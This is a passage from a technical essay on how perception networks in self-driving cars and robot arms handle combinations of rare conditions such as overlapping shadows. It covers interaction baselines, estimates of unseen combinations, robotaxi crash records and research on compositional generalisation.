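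*What Would Removing This Corruption Change?* (Sobolewski, Parashar and colleagues, 2026) tested two robot-arm control networks, OpenVLA and π0.5, in 2,500 simulated episodes each. The episodes covered clean scenes, six visual disturbances such as fog, blur and altered light, all 15 pairs of these, and two sets of three. The researchers then trained a model to estimate how much the risk of failure would drop if one or both disturbances were removed. For several pairs, the estimated drop for OpenVLA from removing both was much larger than the sum of the drops from removing each alone. For π0.5, the combined drop was closer to the sum.

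This is nearly the reverse of the double shadow. OpenVLA failed in 85 per cent of episodes with altered light alone and in 84 per cent with blur alone, so removing one condition probably left another that it could not handle either. The logistic curve gives the same result if each condition subtracts 8 from a score of 6. Success is then close to zero with both conditions, 12 per cent with one and 99.8 per cent with neither. The finding is good evidence that the effect of one condition can depend on another, but it does not show a system that handles each condition alone and fails when they are combined.

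### Measuring an interaction

An *interaction* is the difference between a combination's actual effect and the effect predicted from its individual conditions. Measuring it requires a rule for making that prediction, called a baseline, and several baselines are in use.

Medical statisticians have long studied this problem because they need to know whether two treatments help or hinder each other. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* (Walter and Belo, 2023) gives the standard definitions for a trial in which four groups of patients receive neither treatment, only the first, only the second, or both. For the shadows, let *p*₀₀ be the success rate with neither shadow, *p*₁₀ with only the bridge shadow, *p*₀₁ with only the truck shadow, and *p*₁₁ with both.

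On the additive baseline, the losses in percentage points should add up. The interaction is

$$p_{11} - p_{10} - p_{01} + p_{00}$$

and zero means that there is none. In the logistic example it is 73.1 − 97.1 − 97.1 + 99.8, or −21.3 points.

On the multiplicative baseline, each condition should multiply the rate by a fixed factor. The measure is

$$\frac{p_{11}\,p_{00}}{p_{10}\,p_{01}}$$

and a value of 1 means no interaction. The log-odds baseline applies the same formula to the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), in place of *p*. This is equivalent to letting the losses add up in the logarithm of the odds, which in the logistic model is just the score *s*.

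The table shows the success rate that each of these baselines predicts when both conditions are present, for the logistic example and the lost-backup example. The predictions are calculated from unrounded values.

| Baseline | Logistic example | Lost-backup example |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 94.4% | 97.2% |
| Multiplicative, applied to successes | 94.5% | 97.2% |
| Multiplicative, applied to failures | 65.3% | 64.0% |
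| Log-odds | 73.1% | 73.0% |
| Actual success rate | 73.1% | 64.0% |

In the logistic example, the additive baseline makes the double shadow look far worse than expected. The log-odds baseline predicts it exactly, because the example subtracts the same amount from the score each time. Multiplying failure rates makes the double shadow look *milder* than expected. Counting successes instead of failures reverses this conclusion, even though the four underlying results are the same.

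In the lost-backup example, the failure rates multiply exactly but show an interaction against the log-odds baseline. Quite different mechanisms can produce the same four numbers, so a good fit to one baseline is not enough to identify the mechanism.

Some disagreement between baselines is unavoidable. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* states that if two factors both influence an outcome, the effect of one will vary with the other on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale or both. So saying that two road conditions "interact" means little unless the writer names the baseline.

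The choice between the additive and multiplicative scales should depend on the question. *Annual Research Review*, which deals with disorders of child development, reports general agreement that the additive scale suits public health, where absolute numbers of cases matter, but prefers the multiplicative scale for its own model of how successive risk factors lead to a disorder. Absolute numbers matter in road safety too. If a detector fails in 21 more double-shadow scenes per hundred than its single-shadow tests suggested, those extra failures matter whether or not the two shadows interact on the log-odds scale.

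Log-odds are often more useful for studying how a detector works, because a step of a given size means the same near 0 and 100 per cent as it does in between. *A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing* recommends them as the default for outcomes with a fixed range, and advises reporting two or more scales when the right one is uncertain. That seems sensible for perception tests too, and takes almost no extra work once the four success rates are known.

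### When conditions offset each other

A second condition can also make a scene easier. For example, a truck's shadow that ends beside the painted line can mislead a detector that is sensitive to long edges. If the truck then passes under a bridge that shades the whole road, the paint becomes dimmer, but the misleading edge disappears because the truck no longer has direct sunlight to block.

Suppose the detector succeeds in 99 per cent of scenes with neither condition, 97 per cent with the bridge shadow, 90 per cent with the truck and 96 per cent with both. The additive baseline predicts 88 per cent for both, 8 points below the actual rate. The bridge shadow lowers the success rate by 2 points without the truck but raises it by 6 points with the truck.

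No choice of scale can remove an interaction like this one. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, a genetics study, explains that if a factor raises the outcome in one setting and lowers it in another, any rescaling that preserves the order of the results also preserves the reversal. If neither condition reverses the direction of the other's effect, a suitable rescaling can remove the interaction. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* describes this case as a graph with one line for each setting, in which the lines do not cross. The logistic and lost-backup examples are of this kind, since each condition does harm with or without the other, but the same lanes are lost whatever the scale.

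In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) found that, in simulated driving, moving from countryside to city and from day to night together harmed performance slightly less than either change alone, while some changes of season combined with nightfall were especially harmful.

### The same scene with neither, each and both

To find out which mechanism is at work, an engineer would start with four versions of the same scene: one with neither the bridge nor the truck, one with only the bridge, one with only the truck, and one with both. The road, paint, camera and sun's position stay the same in all four. Repeating this over many scenes gives the four success rates needed for every baseline.

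A simulator should recompute the lighting for each version of a scene. Using filters to add shadows to a photograph gives the wrong brightness where the shadows overlap. If each filter divides brightness by ten, two filters would take sunlit asphalt from 10,000 units to 100. The correct value is close to 1,000, because the first shadow already removes the sun's direct light. Other effects depend on the order of the edits. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) apply one degradation at a time in their main tests, and note that in a sequence such as noise followed by blur, one effect can visually mask another.

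The four success rates measure the size of the interaction. To find its cause, the engineer needs to look at the detector's intermediate outputs and render a few more versions.

If a sunlit strip is causing the error, the detector will report a line where there is no paint, often with high confidence. Moving the truck 20 centimetres to the right closes the gap and should remove the false line, even though it hardly changes the amount of shade on the road.

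If the system has lost its backup cues, it will more likely report a lane line with low confidence, or no line at all. Unlike a test track, a simulator can show the truck without its shadow or the shadow without the truck. Removing the truck while keeping all of its shadow should make the road edge visible again, which should let the system find the lane.

If the failure comes from small losses adding up, each condition should lower the detector's score by about the same amount with or without the other, and lightening either shadow should gradually restore detection. Many networks output confidence values that do not match their actual success rates, so the engineer would have to compare the two before relying on the score.

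The number of scenes limits what such a test can show. With 100 independent scenes per version, the additive interaction in the logistic example has a standard error of about 5 points, which is small enough to detect an interaction of 21 points but not one of 5. Testing against the multiplicative baseline for failures requires far more scenes. At a failure rate of 0.25 per cent, 100 clear scenes will most likely contain no failures, and the ratio then has no usable value. Consecutive video frames can't replace additional scenes because they show almost the same thing.

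The published test closest to the bridge and truck example is the pilot study in the 2026 version of *LanEvil*. Zhang and colleagues combined their four categories of illusion in pairs and tested the lane detector GANet on 100 images of each pair. Traffic obstruction with shadow reduced accuracy the most, by 9.4 points, from 81.0 to 71.6 per cent. On average, GANet lost 7.5 points under one illusion and 8.9 under two. They conclude that the harm grows moderately rather than explosively.

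The data don't fully support that conclusion. In the main benchmark, GANet lost 9.6 points under shadow alone, so at face value adding traffic made no difference. But GANet started from 93.0 per cent in those scenes and 81.0 per cent in the paired ones, so the scenes differed in difficulty. The pilot tested the paired scenes only with neither condition and with both. To measure the interaction, the team would also need to test them with shadow alone and with traffic alone.

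## How often rare conditions coincide, and what a dataset misses

A lane detector's failure on double shadows matters little if cars almost never encounter them, and a network can learn from double shadows directly only if its training data contain some. Both the importance of the failure and the number of training examples depend on how often the two shadows coincide. The shadow frequencies below are illustrative, not measured.

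### One second in ten million frames

Suppose a developer has 10 million training frames. A bridge shadow lies on the road in 1 frame of 1,000, and a truck's shadow lies on the lane marking in 1 of 500. If the two conditions are independent, meaning that the presence of one doesn't change the likelihood of the other, multiplying their frequencies gives how often they occur together. The last row adds a wet road, which appears in 1 frame of 50.

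| Conditions in the frame | Share of frames | Expected frames |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge shadow | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Truck shadow on the marking | 1 in 500 | 20,000 |
| Both shadows | 1 in 500,000 | 20 |
| Both shadows on a wet road | 1 in 25 million | 0.4 |

At 20 frames a second, the whole dataset is about 139 hours of driving. The 20 frames with both shadows may all come from one second of one drive, in which case they would amount to a single example.

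With a wet road, the developer may well have no example at all. If rare events occur independently and the expected number is λ, the chance of seeing none is close to

$$e^{-\lambda}$$

For λ = 0.4, the chance of having no example is 67 per cent. That is optimistic because it treats every frame as a separate draw. If the frames come from continuous video and each encounter fills 20 of them, the expected number of encounters is only 0.02, and the chance of having no example rises to 98 per cent. The same correction changes the figure for the dry double shadow even more. If its 20 expected frames were independent, the chance of having none would be about 1 in 500 million, but if they come from one expected encounter, the chance is 37 per cent. A developer who can store only 10 million frames would therefore do better to keep a few frames from each of many drives.

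### Conditions that occur together or keep apart

Real conditions are seldom independent. A convenient measure of their dependence is the *lift*, the joint frequency divided by what independence would predict:

$$\text{lift} = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(A)\,P(B)}$$

Bridge and truck shadows both need direct sunlight, and both reach further across the road when the sun is low. In the extreme case, they fall on the lane only when the sun is low, which it is in a tenth of all frames. Each shadow is then ten times as common in those frames as it is overall, so a bridge shadow appears in 1 of 100 and a truck shadow in 1 of 50. If the two are independent within low-sun frames, both appear in 1 of 5,000 of them, or 1 of 50,000 frames overall. The lift is 10, so the expected count rises from 20 frames to 200.

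Other pairs of conditions rarely occur together. Rain usually comes with cloud, and cloud removes sharp shadows, so a wet road with a crisp double shadow occurs mainly just after a shower. If a wet road is a tenth as common in double-shadow scenes as it is overall, the 200 frames would contain an average of 200 × 1/50 × 1/10 = 0.4 wet ones. This happens to match the figure for full independence because the two dependences cancel.

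The marginal frequencies alone only loosely limit how often the two conditions coincide. With these figures, the double shadow could appear in anywhere from zero to 10,000 frames, since only 10,000 have a bridge shadow. Counting the double shadows in the dataset does not help much either. If the expected number of encounters is one, a count of zero, two or three would be unremarkable, so the count could not distinguish a lift of 1 from a lift of 2.

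A better way to estimate how often double shadows occur on a given road is to combine the sun's position, calculated from the date, time and place, with maps of bridges, traffic counts for trucks, and weather records for clear skies. An engineer can do this without waiting for a camera to record a double shadow. Comparing the estimate with the dataset would also expose gaps in collection. The earlier invented dataset had 2 double shadows instead of the expected 60, a lift of about 0.03.

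### Rare combinations add up

A list of 100 conditions contains 4,950 pairs, 161,700 sets of three and more than 3.9 million sets of four. Even if each set of three is very rare, scenes that contain at least one set of three missing from the dataset can be common.

Suppose each of the 100 conditions is present in 1 scene of 50, independently of the others. A scene then has two of them on average, and any particular three occur together in 1 scene of 125,000. A dataset of 100,000 separate scenes contains each set of three 0.8 times on average, so about 45 per cent of the sets, some 73,000, never appear in it. Nearly a third of new scenes have three or more conditions, and many of these contain several sets of three (a scene with five conditions contains ten). Overall, about 21 per cent of new scenes include at least one set of three that the dataset lacks.

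With ten times as much data, or a million scenes, only about 54 of the 161,700 sets of three conditions would still be missing. But about 13 per cent of new scenes would contain a set of four that is not in the dataset.

How much this matters depends on whether the fourth condition affects the detector. A detector that handles three conditions together may not be affected by a parked bicycle on the pavement. The counts also assume, to simplify the arithmetic, that all conditions are equally common and independent. On real roads, some conditions are more common than others, and some tend to occur together.

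### Estimating what is missing

A developer can estimate how much of the road the dataset lacks without knowing the frequency of any combination. The method is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. If a sample contains N scenes, and N₁ of the kinds of scene in it appear exactly once, the chance that the next scene is of a kind not yet in the sample is approximately

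$$\hat{P}_{\text{unseen}} = \frac{N_1}{N}$$

To see why, we can remove each scene from the sample in turn and treat it as a new one. Its kind is missing from the remaining scenes exactly when it appeared only once in the sample, which is true of N₁ of the N scenes.

For example, engineers might label every condition present in 1,000 scenes from separate drives and find 120 different combinations. Sixty appear once, 25 appear twice and the other 35 account for the remaining 890 scenes. About 6 per cent of new scenes (60/1,000) should then have a combination missing from the sample, with a standard error of about 1 percentage point.

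The estimate assumes that scenes are independent draws and that new scenes come from the same distribution as the old ones. Video frames are far from independent. If every encounter contributes 20 frames, no combination appears exactly once, so N₁ is zero and the estimate implies that nothing is missing. Counting one scene per drive avoids most of this error. A sample from Phoenix in June cannot support an estimate for Boston in January, because the distributions differ.

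The estimate also depends on the labels. Finer labels, such as the angle of each shadow, produce more combinations that appear only once, which raises the estimate. The 6 per cent covers only new combinations of labelled conditions, so it leaves out any condition that nobody thought to label. It estimates how often unseen combinations will occur, but does not identify them or show whether the car can handle them.

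### The heavy-tail argument

The usual remedy for a missing case is to drive until it turns up, then fix it. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a NASA workshop talk, Koopman (2018) used two imaginary cars to show how this can fail. Each car meets an unsafe "surprise" once per million miles on average and is then tested for a billion miles.

| | Few surprises | Many surprises |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
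| Miles between occurrences of one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Kinds seen in a billion test miles | all, about 10 times each | about 1% |
| Miles between surprises after fixing every kind seen | very long, with luck | 1.01 million |

The two cars look equally safe when testing starts, and both have about 1,000 surprises during the test. But the car with many kinds of surprise is hardly safer after a billion miles of testing and repairs. At that rate, halving its risk would take about 69 billion miles.

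The Good–Turing estimate can distinguish the two cases. In the log of the car with many kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would each be the only one of its kind. Dividing 990 by a billion miles gives a remaining rate of 0.99 per million miles, which agrees with Koopman's figure of 1.01 million miles between surprises. The other car's log would contain almost no one-off surprises. A developer who classifies failures carefully can therefore check which case is closer, though the result depends on how finely they divide failures into kinds.

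Whether real roads resemble the second car's case is an empirical question. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" in the talk. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a summary from the same year, says only that a heavy tail could make a process of driving, failing and fixing inadequate, and concludes that cars must also detect when they are facing a surprise. In 2026 Koopman said more definitely that the number of edge cases is infinite for practical purposes, and that the industry has learned it cannot catch them all. The goal is then to catch enough that the remaining risk is acceptable, which Koopman expects to take at least a decade, if it is possible at all.

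Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, think that, whatever the shape of the tail, the difficulty is that dangerous events are extremely rare among a vast number of variables, so most data carry little information about them. They support this with a theorem about the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts a network's parameters. Training estimates the gradient from a sample of examples. If only a share *p* of examples is informative, the variance of that estimate is at least 1/*p* times what it would be if training ignored the rest. For the double shadow, *p* is 1 in 500,000, so noise in the estimate could easily hide the useful signal.

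The theorem assumes that ordinary examples contribute nothing to the gradient on average, and that the size of an example's contribution is unrelated to its rarity. Liu and Feng say that neither assumption has to hold exactly. But the first is doubtful for a lane detector, which probably learns something about dark paint from frames with one shadow that also helps it with frames that have two.

The main reply to the heavy-tail argument is that a car does not necessarily fail when it meets a combination missing from its training data. Its total failure rate depends on how often each combination occurs and how often the car fails in it, and the calculations so far cover only the first. In the model with 100 conditions, a car that failed at every unseen set of three would fail in a fifth of all scenes, and no company could operate it. The failure rate must be low for most combinations, since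 networks generalise to many that they never saw in training. Liu and Feng list better generalisation as one of three possible remedies, and note that people learn to drive in under 100 hours.

The reply weakens the argument but does not refute it, because Koopman's surprises are already failures. The risk they leave depends on how much each repair fixes. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that every rare problem is different in kind, so patching one leaves the others in place. Koopman's arithmetic relies on the same assumption. If each repair in the second car also fixed 50 related faults, with no overlap, the repairs from the billion test miles would remove about half the risk instead of 1 per cent. An engineer who fixes a double-shadow failure should therefore test whether the repair also works for other pairs of shadows. Koopman also warns that a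 repair may fail on the case it was meant for.

The arithmetic also holds only if surprises arrive one at a time. In *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) point out that a safety argument based on responding to near misses before a similar case causes harm would have to deal with edge cases that occur together. Low sun, for example, reaches every car in a city within the same hour. If it exposes a fault, many cars could be affected before anyone has analysed the first report.

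### The robotaxi crash record

Robotaxis encounter combinations of rare conditions as often as they naturally occur, including combinations nobody planned for, so their crash record is evidence of the total harm. Waymo publishes the largest comparison with human drivers, covering 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 it estimates for human drivers in the same areas. They had 95 per cent fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death, which implies about 3 such crashes, compared with about 58 at the human rate.

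Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but the US road safety regulator requires the crash reports, and anyone can download the data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) made a more independent comparison, though it too relied on Waymo for the mileage. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the reports of driverless crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports a gap of 76 per cent in Phoenix but 35 per cent in San Francisco.

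Both comparisons are strong evidence against the claim that unseen combinations already make robotaxis crash more often than human drivers on the streets where Waymo operates. But they measure the whole service, including the remote staff who advise the cars in unusual situations, and not perception alone. Most of the crashes were probably not perception failures, since Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in only 10 of the 64.

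Both comparisons exclude freeways, so they contain no evidence about the motorway double shadow. Waymo's cities have no appreciable snowfall, and its comparison cannot adjust for time of day. It also gives no separate rate for deaths, because it has too few miles for a statistically meaningful one. Teoh and colleagues found that 2 of the 64 crashes happened on wet roads and 26 in the dark, but could not calculate crash rates because they had no mileage for either condition. Waymo says that the bottleneck is data on human driving and that its own records are detailed. It could therefore publish its own crash rates by condition, and for common pairs of conditions, without waiting for a human benchmark.

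Empty cars complicate the injury figures because they have no occupants to injure. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 cars were empty. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports from state data that nearly half of Waymo's miles now carry no passenger. Empty cars probably explain only part of the difference, because Waymo's comparison also found 82 per cent fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed, and airbags deploy even in empty cars.

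Other companies have published much less. Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*, reports a claim Tesla made on an earnings call in July. Even if "notable" covered every injury crash, 380,000 miles would be too few to show much, because a driver with the human crash rate in Waymo's comparison would have about a 24 per cent chance of covering that distance without an injury crash.

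It is also impossible to tell from a low average crash rate how many faults remain. Suppose perception failures caused all three of Waymo's serious crashes. A single combination of conditions that arises once in 100 million miles and always causes a serious crash could account for them. So could 100 such combinations that each arise once in 10 billion miles, because the total rate is the same, 0.01 crashes per million miles. Fixing the single fault would remove the risk, but if there were 100 faults, about 97 of them would not yet have caused a crash.

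## Whether networks trained on single conditions learn their combinations

No dataset contains every combination of conditions, so a car's safety depends partly on how its network handles combinations missing from its training data. Researchers have studied this mostly with simple images, because they can choose exactly which combinations to leave out of training.

### A grid with empty cells

A hypothetical training set has two attributes with three values each: the shadow of a fixed object (none, bridge or trees) and the shadow of a vehicle (none, truck or bus). It contains six of the nine possible combinations.

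| | No vehicle shadow | Truck shadow | Bus shadow |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fixed shadow | seen | seen | absent |
| Bridge shadow | seen | absent | seen |
| Tree shadow | absent | seen | seen |

Each value appears in two of the training combinations, so the training data includes bridge shadows and truck shadows, but never together. A network that generalises compositionally would find the lane as reliably in the three combinations missing from training as in the other six.

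Training does not directly constrain how the network handles combinations absent from the training data. *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* (2025) points out that generalising to them is ill-posed unless something restricts how attributes produce images, since a bridge and a truck together could otherwise look like anything. Success therefore depends on the images having some regularity and on the network learning it.

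### Six corruptions and 160 compositions

An early controlled test used digital image corruptions as a loose stand-in for weather. Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023), in *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, trained networks on clean images and on images with one of six corruptions: altered contrast, blur, speckled noise, inverted colours, a 90-degree rotation or a swirl. They then tested the networks on 160 combinations of these corruptions, made up of all 30 ordered pairs, 40 sequences of three, and 30 sequences each of four, five and six. They ran the experiment on handwritten characters, small photographs of objects, and faces.

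With ordinary training, accuracy was close to its ceiling on single corruptions and fell with each added corruption. It was far above chance for pairs and fairly good for sets of three, but rarely above chance for five or six. Some of this decline is unavoidable because blur and noise destroy information. But the networks fell short of the ceiling on every pair, including pairs made only of reversible corruptions, such as colour inversion and rotation, which destroy no information. The shortfall on those pairs must therefore come from the networks.

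The team tried two remedies. The first was to train for *invariance*. A network's *representation* of an image is the list of numbers that one of its later layers computes from the image. They changed the loss to reward similar representations for differently corrupted versions of the same image, and different representations for different images. Accuracy on compositions improved only slightly.

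It is easy to see why invariance to single corruptions might not carry over. Let *f*(*x*) be the representation of a clean picture *x*, *B* the blurring and *I* the inversion of colours. Training pushes the network towards *f*(*B*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*) and *f*(*I*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*). For a picture that is blurred and then inverted, success would require

$$f(I(B(x))) = f(B(x)) = f(x)$$

Training covers the second equality. The first requires the network to ignore inversion in blurred pictures, but it has learned to ignore inversion only in sharp ones.

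The measurements fit this explanation. On handwritten characters, Mason and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between a network's accuracy on compositions and how similarly its neurons responded to the single corruptions. Accuracy was higher when the response to a composition resembled the response to one of its parts. The results on object photographs were less clear, because under ordinary training accuracy also correlated positively with the similarity of responses to single corruptions. The changed loss raised the measured invariance only slightly, so the experiment is weak evidence about what much stronger invariance would achieve.

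The second remedy was a separate module for each corruption. The team trained a network on clean pictures, froze it, and then trained each module to convert the network's representation of a corrupted picture back into that of the clean one. For a blurred and inverted picture, they applied both modules in turn. This design had the highest average accuracy in every comparison except pairs of corruptions on faces, where training for invariance was marginally better.

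The comparison favours the modules, because the researchers gave that system, but not the other two, information about which corruptions were present. Training the modules also requires the same picture with and without each corruption. The results varied considerably with the random seed, which sets the starting point of training, mainly because the seed affected where in the network the team placed each module. For each dataset, the main results come from one of three seeds, which the team picked as the most instructive. With a different seed, the modules did substantially worse on faces.

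A system can estimate which conditions are present instead of taking them as input. *CFANet* (2026) describes a network that restores pictures taken in bad weather. The network estimates separate weights for rain, haze and snow from the image, and uses them to control an adapter for each condition. Several weights can be high at once, so the network can represent mixed weather. But the list of conditions is fixed, so a similar design for shadows would have no adapter for the strip of sunlight between a bridge's shadow and a truck's unless its developers had thought of that case.

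*CLEAR* (2026) reports a similar test on a much larger model that handles both images and text. Training on single corruptions raised its average score by 8.9 points on single corruptions of medium strength, but by only 2.7 points on unseen combinations of three. Its score on clean images rose by 3.4 points, so the gain on combinations may just reflect a better model overall. The combinations also seem to have been mild, because the original model scored higher on them than on single corruptions of medium strength. The result shows that a model can gain much more on single corruptions than on their combinations, but it doesn't show how much harder combinations are for such models.

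### More images or more combinations

More data can mean more images of the same combinations or images of more combinations. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) tested the effect of each separately in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*. They took pairs of attributes, such as the colour and identity of a digit, trained networks on some combinations of their values, and tested whether the networks could identify both attributes in the remaining combinations.

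When each attribute had three values and each value appeared in two combinations, as in the shadow grid, the networks were almost perfect on familiar combinations. Their accuracy at recognising digits fell by around 78 per cent on unseen combinations. The drop was much smaller for some attributes, such as the orientation of simple shapes, where it was only 3 per cent.

Training on four times as many images of the same combinations still left drops of 60 to 80 per cent. This was almost inevitable because the experiment used only one combination per value. If every red digit is a 3 and every 3 is red, a network can recognise 3s by colour alone without error, and more images of red 3s will not correct it. An experiment with photographs of real objects is better evidence because it used two combinations per value, and extra images did not help there either.

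On coloured digits, accuracy on unseen combinations rose from 66.0 to 95.1 per cent when each value appeared in eight training combinations instead of four, with ten values per attribute and 60,000 training images in both cases. Uselis and colleagues chose the best version of each network by its score on the same test, so both figures are somewhat optimistic.

A larger dataset does not necessarily contain more of the possible combinations. One study of LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images, found that most pairings of nouns and adjectives in its sample never occur. The rare or missing pairings include plausible ones such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple".

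### Representations that add up

More combinations seem to help because they change how the network represents the attributes. A representation is *linearly factored* if it is the sum of one vector (a list of numbers) for each attribute. With two attributes,

$$r(a,b) = u_a + v_b$$

where *u* depends only on the fixed object's shadow and *v* only on the vehicle's.

For example, suppose a network represents each image by just two numbers:

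| Shadows | Representation |
|---|---|
| Neither | (3, 1) |
| Bridge only | (5, 2) |
| Truck only | (2, 3) |

Suppose the network represents a scene without either shadow as (3, 1). The bridge shadow adds (2, 1) and the truck shadow adds (−1, 2). If the representation is linearly factored, the scene with both shadows must be (3, 1) + (2, 1) + (−1, 2) = (4, 4), even if the network has never processed such an image. A classifier can therefore be prepared for the double shadow without an example of it.

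Uselis and colleagues (2025) prove that two combinations per value are then enough to train a classifier that names both attributes correctly in every absent cell, provided the vectors for different values are distinct enough to tell apart. The proof treats each familiar combination as an equation, so the six familiar cells in the shadow grid give six equations for six unknown vectors, three for the fixed shadows and three for the vehicle shadows. Solving for these vectors and adding them in new pairs gives the vectors for the absent cells.

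The proof describes these equations as independent, but one of them is redundant. Adding any vector to all three fixed-shadow vectors and subtracting it from all three vehicle-shadow vectors leaves every sum unchanged. The result still holds because the absent cells depend only on the sums. The redundancy also helps with the double shadow. The theorem as stated requires two combinations per value, which with two yes-or-no conditions would fill all four cells and leave none to predict. Because one equation is redundant, three cells are enough, as in the worked example.

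The familiar combinations must also connect all the values, as the pattern in the proof does. Suppose a company recorded bridge and tree shadows with trucks and buses in one country, and fence and cliff shadows with vans and trams in another. Every value would appear in two combinations, but the data would not determine the representation of a bridge shadow combined with a tram.

The larger difficulty is that the theorem assumes networks already have additive representations, which would let them generalise from very few combinations. When Uselis and colleagues trained networks from scratch, strongly additive representations appeared only once training covered more than about 75 per cent of the combinations. Accuracy on unseen combinations then exceeded 90 per cent on most datasets. It was 60 to 80 per cent when coverage was between 25 and 75 per cent, and no better than chance when coverage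 was below 10 per cent.

### Why the directions should be at right angles

In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) asked what a network's representations must look like if it does handle every combination. They considered yes-or-no attributes and a final linear layer. After standard training on any of a specified family of training sets, this layer had to classify every combination correctly, and its probabilities had to be the same whichever set was used.

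They proved that the representations must then be linearly factored, and that the changes caused by different attributes must be orthogonal (at right angles). Under these assumptions, the two properties are also sufficient. One of the families of training sets they considered is very close to training on single conditions. Each set has one base scene, plus one scene for each condition with only that condition changed. For ten conditions, that is 11 scenes out of 1,024 possible combinations.

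The worked example shows why the angle matters. The changes (2, 1) and (−1, 2) are at right angles. In the long run, a linear classifier trained on the three familiar scenes to detect bridge shadows uses the score 2*x* + *y*, where *x* and *y* are the two numbers in the representation. The two scenes without a bridge score 7 and the one with a bridge scores 12, so the dividing line is at 9.5. The double shadow, at (4, 4), also scores 12, so the classifier correctly detects the bridge shadow in it.

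Now suppose the truck shadow adds (−2, 0) instead. The representations are still additive, and training produces the same classifier. It is correct on all three training scenes, but the double shadow is now at (3, 2) and scores only 8, so the classifier misses the bridge.

A lane detector must report a third attribute, the position of the line, without letting shadows change it, but it doesn't need to identify the shadows. A shadow that moves the representation partly in the direction that encodes the line's position could shift the reported line, and two shadows could shift it further.

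In existing networks, the representation of an image is only partly a sum of one vector per attribute. Uselis and colleagues examined CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, three families of networks pretrained on large image collections, whose features developers can reuse for driving. Such a sum accounted for roughly 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in their representations, compared with 12 to 42 per cent for a random baseline. The vectors for different attributes were nearly at right angles to each other, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 (zero is a right angle). Networks with more additive representations also did better on unseen combinations, though better training in general could partly explain this correlation.

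The theorem applies when the main network is kept fixed and only the final layer is retrained. If the main network already has the right structure, scenes with single conditions are enough to train that layer. But developers usually train a whole detector on one dataset, and the theorem does not show that single-condition scenes would produce the right structure in the main network. The 2025 experiments suggest that they often would not.

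### Which pairs are hard

Some pairs of attributes are much harder to combine than others. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained more than 5,000 models on six image datasets with labelled attributes. In one set of tests, they removed some combinations of two attributes from training and had the models identify both attributes.

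Shape and size were consistently hard to combine. On dSprites, a set of plain geometric shapes, most networks classified both correctly in 100 per cent of familiar combinations but in 0 per cent of unseen ones, which is worse than random guessing. A likely explanation is that the networks had learned from their training data that the unseen combinations never occur. Size and height were also hard to combine in another dataset, while colour and size were much easier to combine in a set of rendered scenes.

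Camposampiero and colleagues speculate that shape and size are intrinsically hard to combine, possibly because of causal interactions between them. Both affect an object's outline, whereas the colour of a wall and the size of an object affect largely separate features of an image. By that reasoning, two shadows should also be hard to combine, because both change the brightness of the same road surface. This is only an analogy from toy images, but it is a reason not to assume that a network that handles rain and traffic together would also handle two shadows.

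Using a separate network for each attribute raised accuracy on the unseen dSprites pairs to 84 per cent on average, and was the best design for almost every pair of attributes. This agrees with Mason's finding that separate modules help. However, the extra networks increased the number of parameters by 300 to 600 per cent in the comparison of network sizes. A smaller design that separated only the first layer beat a standard network by 23 percentage points on average, with at most 16 per cent more parameters.

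Networks handle a new set of three attribute values much better if they have already seen every pair within it. On dSprites, ResNet-50, a standard network, scored 24.7 per cent when the test images contained unseen pairs, and 88.3 per cent when only sets of three or more were new. The missing sets of three in the earlier calculation are therefore less worrying, because each pair of conditions appeared in about 40 of the 100,000 scenes.

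The studies disagree about whether pretraining helps. In the 2025 tests by Uselis and colleagues, every pretrained network did better on unseen combinations than a network trained from scratch. Camposampiero and colleagues found that pretrained networks generally did worse. One difference is that the first team kept the pretrained features fixed and trained a small classifier on them, while the second retrained the whole network. Retraining may have damaged some of the useful structure in the pretrained features, though neither study tested this directly.

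### From simple images to roads

Real shadows do not combine the way the laboratory corruptions do. In the earlier example, either shadow alone darkens asphalt from 10,000 units to 1,000, and adding the second changes little. If the two changes in brightness added, the overlap would be at −8,000 units, which is impossible. A network could still represent the two shadows additively, but it would have to learn a non-additive calculation to produce that representation.

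Separate modules would have the same problem. Suppose one module corrects for bridge shadows and another for truck shadows, each by making the affected area ten times as bright. Applying both to the overlap would raise the asphalt to 100,000 units, ten times its brightness in full sun. The laboratory corruptions don't cause this problem because each is applied to the result of the one before, so undoing them in reverse order makes sense.

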